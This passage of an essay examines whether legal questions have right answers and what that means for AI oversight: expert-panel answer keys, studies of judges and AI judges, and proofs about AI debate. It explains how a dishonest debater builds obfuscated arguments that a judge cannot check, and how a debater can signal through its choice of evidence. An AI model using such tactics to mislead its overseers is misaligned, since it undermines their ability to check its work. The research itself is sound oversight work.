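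Capps also points out that judges almost never admit in their opinions that the law doesn't settle a case. On this view, the simplest explanation is that the judges are sincere and correct. Coleman and Leiter's warning about reading too much into how lawyers talk applies here too.

Where a rule says only that a court "may" do something, Capps relies on a legal duty of officials to use their discretion for the common good, which the article calls the Public Trust Rule. Capps concedes that this may seem an "empty victory" to anyone who hoped the law would keep judges' policy views out of their decisions. Raz could accept much of this argument and still deny that the resulting answer is a legal one. Shapiro explains that Raz compares these cases to those in which a court has to apply foreign law, which doesn't become local law as a result. Whether or not the answer counts as a legal one, someone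 checking it would have to evaluate a moral argument.

### Yellow houses and polling hours

Capps tests whether vagueness leaves gaps in the law by imagining a ban on yellow houses and a row of 21 houses whose colours change gradually from clearly yellow to clearly orange. The law seems to have no answer for the houses in the middle.

One reply is that the burden of persuasion settles these cases. By default, the party asking a court to act has to persuade it. If it is neither true nor false that a house is yellow, the government can't show that it is yellow, so the owner wins. If it is unclear who bears the burden, the party asking the court to act must also persuade it on that point.

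This produces a winner but doesn't always answer the question the parties were arguing about. Suppose it is neither true nor false that the Sunday contract is valid. Whoever sues and bears the burden will lose, whether Tom sues to enforce the contract or Tim sues first for a declaration that it is invalid. The same contract gets opposite results depending on who sues, so a memo could be right about who will be entitled to win and still have no basis for sentence 5.

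The other reply is *epistemicism*, which holds that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. One house in the row is the last yellow one. Its position might depend on how all speakers of the language are disposed to use "yellow", which nobody knows in enough detail. Capps treats balancing tests the same way. When a US state cuts its polling hours, courts weigh the burden on voters against the state's reasons. Opening the polls from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. would clearly be acceptable, and opening them from 6:00 to 6:01 a.m. clearly would not. If the state starts with the shorter period and adds one minute at a time, the hours must become acceptable at some particular minute.

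A theory with a middle zone, in which neither side outweighs the other, needs two sharp edges instead of one, so it still implies that one minute could make the difference, which is hard to believe. Adding zones to blur those edges produces four edges, then eight. If defenders of the middle zone have to say that its edges exist but that nobody knows where they are, they can hardly object when an epistemicist says the same about a single boundary.

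The legal philosopher John Finnis objects that without a common measure for different values, neither option can be better than the other before someone chooses. Capps responds that recovering from a serious illness is obviously worth more than learning how often George Washington blinked on a particular day in office, although health and knowledge have no common unit. Whatever explains this comparison might also explain closer ones, but it might not. Capps claims only that epistemicism is plausible, since philosophers still dispute it.

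Epistemicism also fits "yellow" better than "sacrilegious". Dworkin distinguishes a vague word from a concept that people understand in competing ways. An ordinary Sunday contract is clearly not sacrilegious if sacrilege depends on what the parties promise, but clearly is if sacrilege includes doing business on a holy day. The contract isn't a borderline case on either understanding, so no one could use a hidden boundary to work out which understanding is correct.

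### Estimating the right answer

Capps argues that a boundary nobody can locate can still guide a court judge, because the right result is always *estimable*, meaning that a competent judge can make at least a minimally educated guess. This is a reply to the philosopher Roy Sorensen, who argues that a judge who cannot even try to discover the answer "is stuck". People cut two tablespoons of butter from a stick without knowing exactly where the second one ends, and they guess how many jelly beans are in a jar when the rules forbid opening it. Similarly, a court judge can base a guess on experience of life and language even in the closest cases.

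The comparison leaves out that people become good at estimating by checking their guesses. A cook can weigh the butter afterwards, and someone can count the jelly beans, but no one can check a judge's answer in a close legal case this way. An appeal court may correct the first judge, but it is making an estimate too, so it is hard to tell whether experience makes a judge's guesses about close cases more accurate or only more confident.

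An overseer could still train a system on rough estimates if their errors were random, but not if the estimates shared a bias. Without an answer key, it would be hard to tell whether the errors were random or biased.

### The judge under ideal conditions

Dworkin and Capps leave some doubt about what makes a legal answer right when court judges disagree. Coleman and Leiter approach this by comparing kinds of claim. Whether ice cream is tasty depends on the person eating it, and whether a coat is fashionable depends on what most people in the community think. A claim is *strongly objective* if its truth doesn't depend on what people believe or could find evidence for.

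None of these seems to suit law. If legal facts were strongly objective, it would be unclear how courts could discover them. Making one's beliefs fit together, for example, doesn't guarantee that they match something independent of all belief. If the majority view of judges fixed the law, as it fixes fashion, there would be no right answer where judges disagreed, and the whole profession could never be mistaken. Yet lawyers think it has been, for instance in the era of *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation.

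Coleman and Leiter propose *modest objectivity*, on which the right answer is what people would conclude under ideal conditions for judging. Colour works like this. A thing is red if it looks red in good white light to people with normal vision, even if everyone has so far seen it only in the dark. For law, the ideal judge:

- knows all the relevant facts and authoritative legal sources
- is fully rational
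- has no personal bias for or against either party
- has as much empathy and imagination as possible, where the case calls for weighing people's interests
- knows enough about the society to see which similarities and differences between cases matter

Coleman and Leiter think Dworkin is committed to modest objectivity, because his Hercules is a judge under ideal conditions. But they don't accept the right-answer thesis, since they think even such a judge will sometimes find no single right answer. Their account therefore explains what it would mean for an answer to be right, but doesn't imply that there always is one. Coleman favours modest objectivity for law, while Leiter leans towards the view that makes law more like fashion.

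The last condition on the list is a problem in Tom's case, because Tom and Tim disagree about whether the day of signing is a relevant difference. If an ideal judge must be able to see which differences are relevant, the definition assumes the answer they are looking for. If an ideal judge needs only a good general knowledge of the society, two ideal judges might read *Ashdown* differently. Coleman and Leiter doubt that morality has clear ideal conditions, since people disagree even about whether a good moral judge should be impartial towards family. As positivists, they think legal truth usually doesn't depend on moral truth, but the two may be hard to separate in a case that depends on what a sacrilege statute is for.

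The other conditions are more useful to an overseer, who can often tell, without knowing the right answer, that a judge didn't meet them. A judge who accepted Tom's memo after reading the preamble, but before anyone produced the later committee report, did not have all the legal sources. This is a reason to reopen the verdict, although it doesn't show that the verdict was wrong.

### Having an answer, knowing it and proving it

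Much of this dispute becomes clearer if one separates three claims: that there is a right answer, that someone can know it, and that someone can prove it to others. If epistemicism is true, there is a last yellow house, but nobody can know which it is. In the third Copperfield game, a perceptive reader might know, for good reasons, that the affair best explains David's conduct, and still be unable to convince an equally careful opponent. The demonstrability thesis is tempting partly because it lets people conclude directly from a lack of proof that there is no right answer.

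Rewarding a system for reaching the right answer to a legal question makes sense only if there is one. The rewards will track that answer only if someone can know it, or at least estimate it. If an expert knows the answer but can't prove it, a lay judge can benefit only by trusting the expert, which brings back the problem of choosing whom to trust. The judge also can't treat being persuaded as proof, because bad arguments can be persuasive too.

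An evaluator could ask whoever wrote Tom's memo whether sentence 7 means "The contract is valid, and no competent lawyer could deny it" or "The better view is that the contract is valid." One respectable argument for Tim would refute the first claim, since it is a claim of proof. The second claim is only that the reasons for Tom are stronger, so the same argument would show that the memo was wrong only if it outweighed those reasons.

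## Expert agreement in place of an answer key

If nobody can prove which view of Tom's contract is better, an overseer could ask several qualified lawyers and treat the majority's answer as correct. Researchers already do something similar when testing AI systems on questions without an answer key. The value of such a vote depends on exactly what the experts judged and why they agreed or disagreed.

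### Sixteen contracts professors

For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen US professors who teach contract law from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions like those first-year students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor then answered ten questions that others had written, spending about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 at a similar length. NotebookLM could consult the casebook.

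Finally, the professors compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and had to choose the one they would rather give to a student, with no ties allowed. Over 2,918 comparisons, the AI answers won about 75% of their contests with professors' answers, and all sixteen professors chose the AI answer more often than not. The AI advantage was about the same for every type of question. The professors could also flag an answer as harmful to learning. The average rate was 3.5% for AI answers and 12.1% for professors' answers, though individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%. Professors would presumably have written better answers with more time, so the experiment is a fair test of the quick answers they give in office hours, but not of work that is prepared more carefully, such as legal opinions.

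AI answers might have won because of how they were written. To test this, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer, including its length, readability, confidence of tone and number of legal references, and used them to predict the professors' choices. Longer answers won more often. Answers that were easier to read lost more often, as did answers with more teaching devices, such as questions to the student. The AI answers still won more often than these features predicted, which makes it less likely that the professors were just rewarding length. But the features came from word counts and sentence structure, so polish that these measures miss could still explain part of the gap.

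The researchers also tried an AI model, Llama-4 Maverick, as a judge. For each professor, they measured how often the professor and the model each matched the majority vote of the other professors. The model matched it about as often as the best-matching professor did. It then judged 42,652 pairs of answers from a wider set of systems, ranking Claude Opus 4.7 first and the human professors last. The agreement test was partly easy to pass, because a judge that always preferred the AI answer to the professor's would also have matched the majority most of the time. A model that has learned to match a majority will also reproduce any mistake the majority shares.

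### How much the professors agreed

Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors were applying a shared professional standard. Their main evidence is how often two professors who saw the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a colleague, made the same choice.

| Type of question | What it asks for | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Case or code | What a case or statute says | 0.68 |
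| Doctrine | An explanation of a legal concept | 0.65 |
| Hypothetical | How the law applies to new facts | 0.65 |
| Policy | The reasons for a rule, or its effects | 0.77 |

They compare these figures with a minimum that the AI's win rate supposedly implies. If K professors judge a pair and m of them are in the minority, the two quantities are:

observed agreement = 1 − 2m(K − m) ÷ K(K − 1)

minimum agreement = 1 − 2m ÷ K

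Observed agreement can never be lower than the minimum, and it is higher whenever the minority has at least two members. If ten professors split five against five, observed agreement is 0.44 and the minimum is 0. The gap between the two is largest when the panel is evenly divided, so it can't be evidence of a shared standard.

A better comparison is with professors who vote independently. If each picks Gemini 76% of the time, regardless of what the answers contain, two of them will agree about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). Agreement was barely above that on hypotheticals and doctrine, and well above it only on policy. The comparison is rough because 76% is an average over all the questions.

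Another result in the study is stronger evidence of a shared standard. Professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over the AI's if the other professors also tended to prefer that colleague's answers, a pattern that purely private tastes would not produce. So a shared standard probably exists, at least among these sixteen people, but the agreement figures support it less than the paper suggests.

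The professors' standard was for good answers to students, which is different from correct law. The instructions told them to consider clarity, accuracy and usefulness for teaching, then use their overall judgment. Salinas and colleagues say that two opposing answers can both be of high quality. A professor could admire both Tom's memo and Tim's, and a whole panel could agree that Tom's was better written while dividing evenly over whether the contract is valid. That would also explain how agreement could be highest on policy questions, which have no single correct answer.

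Few of the questions were much like Tom's. The question writers labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, seven as depending on a vague standard and three as lacking a clear rule or precedent. In one of the seven, an aunt promises her nephew a monthly payment if he quits his part-time job to study, and the question is whether his quitting makes her promise binding. The study records which explanation of this problem the professors preferred, but not whether they thought the promise was binding.

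### The same case, different rulings

Other experiments have asked lawyers and court judges to decide a case. In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani gave more than 1,500 law students statutes and facts from US Supreme Court cases. The students said which side they wanted to win on policy grounds and, setting that preference aside, which side had the better reading of the statute.

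The students were not good at setting their policy preferences aside. In one case, the question was whether a seller of pornographic videos had to know that a performer was under 18. Depending on their policy preference, between 16% and 89% of students thought the defendant's reading fitted the text better. When other students were asked which reading *ordinary readers* would prefer, the range shrank to between 57% and 63%. The new wording helped less in some other cases, and students' predictions of court decisions also followed their preferences.

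Preferences also affect whether people think a question is open. Blackman (2009), in *New Article*, describes an earlier survey by the same researchers. It separated two meanings of "ambiguous": that the reader is unsure what a text means, and that ordinary readers would disagree about it. Farnsworth and colleagues report that students with strong policy preferences were much less likely to call a statute ambiguous when giving their own opinion. An overseer therefore can't simply ask experts whether the Sunday question has a clear answer, because those who care most about Sundays may be the most likely to say yes.

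These were students, most of them in their first semester. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment with more experienced participants, 32 US federal judges. Each judge spent 55 minutes on a realistic appeal from an international tribunal, in which the researchers varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

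With so few judges, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent. In another experiment, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case. It found no effect of sympathy, but at best weak evidence that the law made a difference or that a firm rule constrained the judges more than a flexible standard did.

Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compared how 91 students from elite US law schools and 31 federal judges decided the same appeal. The students' decisions followed the law rather than their sympathies, while the judges' decisions followed their sympathies rather than the law. A panel's verdict can therefore depend on who counts as qualified. An overseer who recruited students because they are cheaper would get an answer key that experienced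 judges might not endorse, though it isn't obvious that the judges' key would be better.

### Panels of AI models

AI models are cheaper still. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, which followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic portrayal, much as the students had. In a 2026 follow-up, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges and an AI had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI again applied the rules strictly.

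Strict rule-following is not clearly an advantage. In a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Norton, Posner and Saran call the human judges' apparent weakness "actually a strength", because they can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad outcome. Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than the professionals. They assume the professionals are better, which the experiment gives some reason to doubt. A defendant's pleasant character was irrelevant to the appeal, so ruling for him because of it looks like a mistake, even if judges are sometimes right to bend rules for good reasons.

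A model can also be consistent without agreeing with other models. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* compares five leading AI systems, over 158,388 decisions, on whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about this question, partly because they disagree about whether keeping a promise matters apart from its effects. An overseer who asked GPT-5 a hundred times would get the same answer each time, but that agreement would mostly reflect one model's view of promises.

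### Generative interpretation

Some lawyers want courts to use AI models to interpret legal texts. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the dispute depended partly on whether a contractor's installation of an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked AI models what the word ordinarily means and discussed their replies in a concurring opinion. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman call this practice generative interpretation. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, had Claude write whole judicial opinions from case files.

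In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein raise two objections to the practice. The first is that it is unreliable, because small changes to the model, its settings or the question can reverse the answer. The second is that even if its answers were steady, it might not measure what its supporters think it measures.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) put 138 short scenarios about insurance cover to 15 models in nine formats. One format asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", another reversed this to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. The model gave the same judgment in all nine formats for only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios in the basic format, so they can't have been responding to the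 facts.

Some of this instability comes from awkward wording. In one format, the model is asked whether it *disagrees* that someone is *not* covered, which confuses people too. But even without the four most troublesome formats, the judgments were unanimous in only a third of cases. Someone who wanted a particular reading could try different wordings until one produced it.

The second test compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had judged the same scenarios. GPT-4 came closest to the human judgments. With the probability cut-off that best fit the human answers, it matched the majority 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time. In one miss, a sculptor's bathtub full of paint cracked and leaked through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover under a policy for escaping water, but only 17% of people did.

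Most of these models were small, and all are now old. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5, when allowed to reason before answering, was fairly robust to changes of format, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. Sensitivity to format therefore seems to be shrinking faster than disagreement with people, and a model that is less sensitive to format could just give the same wrong answer more often.

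Grimmelmann and colleagues argue more broadly that good legal prose is no longer much evidence that anyone has done the reasoning, because language models can write a plausible judgment for either side on request. A teacher who reads a good exam answer infers that the student understood the course, because it used to be hard to write one otherwise. Readers of a well-argued judgment similarly infer that the court reasoned its way to the result. A correct mathematical proof is still good if the mathematician says it came from a divine message, but a judge who said the same about a ruling would undermine it.

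This argument is mainly about what gives a court's decision its authority, and Tom's memo has no such authority. A lawyer can assess the memo's reasons no matter how its author arrived at them. Human judgments were also weaker evidence of reasoning than the argument assumes, since the federal judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the facts that seem to have influenced them. But the point about exams applies directly to an overseer. Someone who can't fully evaluate a memo will be tempted to treat its fluency as a sign of careful work, and fluency is very weak evidence of care when an AI system wrote the memo.

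Unikowsky suggested checking AI judges by giving them a few hundred briefs and comparing their decisions with the courts'. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that nobody would let a dog decide cases, even if its choice between labelled food bowls reliably matched the courts' rulings. Unikowsky's test would also count a court's mistakes as correct answers.

The best defense of generative interpretation compares it with the alternatives rather than appealing to persuasive prose. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) takes up the old suspicion that judges cite dictionaries and rules of interpretation as "window-dressing" for results they already prefer. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Martínez compared GPT-4 with judges, lawyers and laypeople on words from decided cases. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the items, and Martínez concluded that models can track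 ordinary people's consensus at least as well as the court does. Purushothama and colleagues think an error rate of about a fifth is still too high for a court to take the answers at face value.

Martínez's comparison is a good answer to anyone who assumes that judges' intuitions are reliable. It works because the question is narrow enough for a survey to settle. Researchers can find out what most people understand by "landscaping" and use that as the answer key. Newsom seems to accept a similarly narrow role for models. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, he sees them as a reference point for how people use words but doesn't want judges to ask them how to decide the case. Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025) explains that this role would still leave much undecided, because applying a legal term always involves a judgment about values. Even a perfect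 survey of how people use "sacrilegious" would probably show that they disagree about Sunday contracts, which everyone in Tom's case already knew.

### Error, an open question or different values

Experts may disagree because some of them have made a mistake, because the law leaves the question open, or because they hold different values. A vote count doesn't show which of these reasons applies, but an overseer can collect evidence that helps to distinguish them.

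Suppose 20 lawyers separately read the file on Tom's contract, and 12 call the contract valid. An overseer who used the majority as an answer key would record "valid". But the lawyers also wrote down their reasons, and five of the 12 relied on the preamble to the original bill. The overseer sends everyone the later committee report that supersedes it, without revealing how anyone voted. All five change their minds, and the count is now 13 to 7 for "invalid".

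The lawyers' changed answers are good evidence of error, because the lawyers were responding to a document they had missed and could say why it mattered. If they had changed their answers only after learning how their colleagues voted, they might have been deferring to the majority. Asking the same lawyer again a few months later, without new information, would help identify careless answers, which should vary more than considered ones.

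It also helps to know what the experts are unsure about. Garner, in *Bryan Garner on Words*, distinguishes uncertainty about what a word means from uncertainty about how the words fit together. The first calls for dictionaries and evidence of usage, and the second calls for grammatical analysis and comparison with similar provisions. Two lawyers who seem to disagree about Sundays may be answering different questions about the statute.

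To look for differing values, the overseer could borrow Spamann and Klöhn's design. Half of a new group of lawyers would read that Tim is a devout shopkeeper who regrets signing on a Sunday, and the other half would read that he wants to escape the contract because he has found a better price. If Tim's motive is legally irrelevant but the second group is much more likely to call the contract valid, sympathy is influencing the answers. The overseer could also ask each lawyer, as Farnsworth and colleagues did, what the law *should* be. If nearly all the lawyers who answer "invalid" think the state should protect holy days, and hardly any of the others do, differing values probably explain much of the split.

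The two results should be treated differently. Sympathy for Tim is a bias on almost any theory of law, but a view about whether the state should protect holy days may be part of the legal argument if, as Dworkin thinks, political morality helps determine what the law is. In that case, removing every influence of values from the panel would also remove some of the reasons that bear on the answer. The correlation could also arise because lawyers come to approve of whatever they think the statute says.

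An open question should look different from both. The lawyers would have read the same sources and answered one another's objections, and their votes would not follow their sympathies or policy views. The overseer could then ask them whether a competent court could lawfully rule the other way, and how other competent lawyers would answer. The second question is useful because strong preferences make people less willing to admit that a text is ambiguous. If most lawyers on both sides say that either ruling would be lawful, that is fairly good evidence that the profession regards the question as open.

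A split among the lawyers is weaker evidence that the question *is* open. Someone who accepts the right-answer thesis would expect the same split in a hard case whose right answer nobody can prove, and a larger panel would not settle the matter. Even a unanimous panel could be wrong, because real experts lack the full information and freedom from bias of Coleman and Leiter's ideal judge. The overseer can still record how the lawyers split, which reasons each side gave and which votes changed after a correction. Recording only "valid" or "invalid" would lose this information, and a system trained on those labels would learn to predict the majority's vote.

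## What the proofs about debate assume

Panel members vote on a whole legal question, but debate is supposed to require people to judge only a small piece of it. Several theorems give conditions under which judging that piece is enough to settle the rest. These theorems provide the strongest guarantees in scalable oversight. They come from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

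### From a long argument to a single step

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. They work out which questions this judge could settle with increasing amounts of help.

| What the judge sees | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
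| Only the question | Those a polynomial-time algorithm can answer | P |
| One supporting statement | Those whose "yes" answers such an algorithm can check, given the right evidence | NP |
| A statement and a reply | Those where "yes" means that some statement survives every possible reply | Σ₂P |
| Many turns, up to a polynomial number | Those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

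The last row is the main theorem. Any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a question about a game in which two players take turns making statements and a judge then says yes or no: can the first player always get a yes, whatever the other player replies? A debate is one play of this game. If both systems play perfectly, the one arguing for "yes" wins exactly when "yes" is the right answer.

A debate can shrink a huge dispute to a single small question. Suppose one system claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. It has to divide its total between the two halves of the range, say 95 below 500 and 75 above. The opponent knows that the second figure should be 73 and challenges it. The first system then divides the 75 in the same way. After about ten rounds, they disagree only about whether one number is prime, and the judge can check that. Nobody could count all the primes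 of up to 300 digits one by one, but a debate about the total would take only about 1,000 rounds.

Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies and don't expect trained systems to solve every PSPACE problem. The theorem also assumes optimal play, which is demanding. For example, the opponent has to know how many primes each half contains to choose the correct half to challenge.

### Errors that neither side can find

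Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which can arise when the debaters have limited computing power. One side gives a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. Both sides know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the mistake.

Their simplest example is a very large product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Dividing the range further doesn't help, because the opponent will nearly always choose a part that contains no factor.

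Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Honest arguments could look much the same. Some partly expanded ones already had about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the end of a branch to favour the honest side. If an argument needs 100 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all are sound is only 37%.

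A legal version might be a chain of forty analogies leading from altar vessels in *Ashdown* to every contract signed on a Sunday. Each case would differ only slightly from the one before. Tom's side might be sure the chain goes wrong somewhere but be unable to say where.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. They also think experts can be justifiably confident of an answer much more often than they can write an argument for it that a layperson could check. For example, an experienced contracts lawyer may know at once that no court would accept a particular reading of a contract, but need many pages to explain why.

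### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring one system to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other system points to a step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge does far less work than the debater. The paper's opening example is a model that drafts laws or contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but having an expert read every draft would be too expensive.

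The protocol relies on *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions separate copies of its opponent that can't see what the opponent said later. Barnes and colleagues introduced this to stop debaters from changing what their words meant. In the Sunday case, a system could use "the thing promised" to mean the goods when discussing *Ashdown* and the purpose of the contract when discussing Tom and Tim. A copy questioned before the challenge has to choose a meaning without knowing which will be more convenient.

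According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument written out fully enough for people to judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

The proof treats human judgment as an *oracle*, a box that answers questions but can't be opened. People don't always give the same answer, so the oracle has some probability of saying yes to each question. Small changes in these probabilities can add up over a long computation, and the theorem therefore needs a limit on how much they matter. Let M be the instructions for reaching an answer, O the oracle, and O′ any other oracle. M is *K-Lipschitz* at O if

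sup over x of |P(M says yes to x using O) − P(M says yes to x using O′)| < K × sup over z of |P(O says yes to z) − P(O′ says yes to z)|

Here x is the main question, z is a question put to a person, and "sup" means, in effect, the largest value. If K is 5 and the probability of each human answer changes by at most 0.01, the probability of the final answer changes by less than 0.05.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for such a computation, an honest debater defending a true claim convinces the judge at least three-fifths of the time, and a dishonest one defending a false claim does so at most two-fifths of the time. Repeating the debate widens the gap. The number of human judgments needed grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. Even with K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human judgment on a disputed step.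 The theorem describes how the number of judgments grows, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how many a real debate would need.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that explore only part of an argument, but no longer requires the second system to find the mistake.

1. The *prover* gives an answer and divides its argument into subclaims.
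2. The *estimator* gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The prover divides that subclaim in turn, and they continue until a person can judge what is left.

The prover earns rewards by correctly predicting whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low. Suppose one of 100 subclaims is false and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. The prover will usually pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only one percentage point, so it earns almost nothing by hiding the mistake.

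But an estimator could also defeat a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about every part of it. The proof excludes this with a condition called *ρ-stability* (ρ is the Greek letter rho). Take the true answers to the subclaims. Now consider any way of randomly changing them in which each single answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The division into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

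P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies favour it, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning that majority would require reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. This example uses the definition of ρ in the July 2026 version of the paper, which corrects an error in the earlier version.

An honest prover with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. Against a suitable estimator, a prover that answers only 60% of questions correctly can expect at most 60% of that amount, plus a small error term. This second result holds whether or not the argument is stable. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say stability matters for usefulness but not for safety.

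The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular one can still be wrong. The estimator's work may also grow very quickly with the number of subclaims at each level, because the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

### A protocol that prices sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that removes the first catch. The first system divides its claim into subclaims and answers each one. If the second system shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, the first system loses. Otherwise, the second system picks a subclaim at random to examine further. It uses the structure of the argument to work out how likely it should be to pick each subclaim, and it doesn't need to know which one is false.

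The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, which is equivalent to ρ. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority, one bad paper overturns it and ρ is 50. The second system must check all 50. If two-thirds of the papers support it, ρ is about 4, and a random check of one supporting paper has about a one-in-four chance of exposing a false claim.

Over d levels, a single run exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, there are 970,299 smallest claims. If ρ is 4, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the false answer, and about 300 runs would expose it 99% of the time. The bound holds for every question, and honesty is each system's best strategy whatever the other does.

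Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only put questions to human judgment, because finding the flaw then takes on the order of ρ^d questions. Some classical proof systems avoid such limits by using the code of the computation they check, but nobody has the code for human judgment.

### One adviser, fallible judges and honest steering

A second debater may not always be necessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) construct proofs in which a single system convinces a much weaker checker. In one of their settings, the result must stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers change, so that the checker can test a random sample of them. They defend this condition by saying that human judgment is error-prone anyway, and that an output that depends on every answer being right is "not very meaningful". But many legal conclusions depend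 on one answer, and lawyers don't usually think that makes them meaningless.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for mistakes by the person checking. The person accepts a claim after it has passed enough checks, and the proof limits the chance of ever accepting a false one. The proof requires a bound on how often a false claim would pass each check. For a conference schedule with J requirements, a random check catches a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that a lawyer's next question would reveal the committee report that undermines Tom's preamble.

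A proof that honest play wins doesn't show that a system can learn to play honestly. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, note that earlier work mostly assumes the debaters know how the judge decides. When debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts, two opposed debaters can never learn to solve some problems that cooperating debaters can learn to solve with only a constant number of mistakes.

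Their result about judging errors is more worrying for law. In some problems, the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge is wrong k times. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels apart from a few errors, its error rate can fall to that of the labels. A debater sees only verdicts, so a small rate of bad verdicts can leave it with a much higher rate of wrong answers. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often real training would go this badly.

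Debaters have some freedom in choosing evidence even when the verdict is correct. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a system that argues truthfully that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also suggests someone neglected its maintenance. They prove that small biases of this kind can convey a lot over many rounds while barely affecting who wins.

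### Who answers the smallest question

The debate proofs treat people's answers to the smallest questions as the standard of truth. That is reasonable for claims that people can look up. If a debate about Tom's contract comes down to whether anyone in *Corrow* mentioned Good Friday, people can read the judgment and will agree on the answer.

A debate could also come down to whether the court in *Ashdown* meant to state a general rule. In doubly-efficient debate, one system might predict that 70% of raters would say yes. If the other disputes the figure, the judge polls raters and checks whether the prediction was close. If it was, the system has correctly predicted what raters think, but the protocol doesn't test whether the raters are right. If they all lean towards a sympathetic party, as the federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment seem to have done, the honest strategy is to predict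 their biased answers.

The nearest legal counterpart to this standard is Coleman and Leiter's modest objectivity, which also defines a right answer by what people would conclude, but under ideal conditions. An overseer can only ask the raters who are available. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed the case of an oracle that answers some questions wrongly as an open problem.

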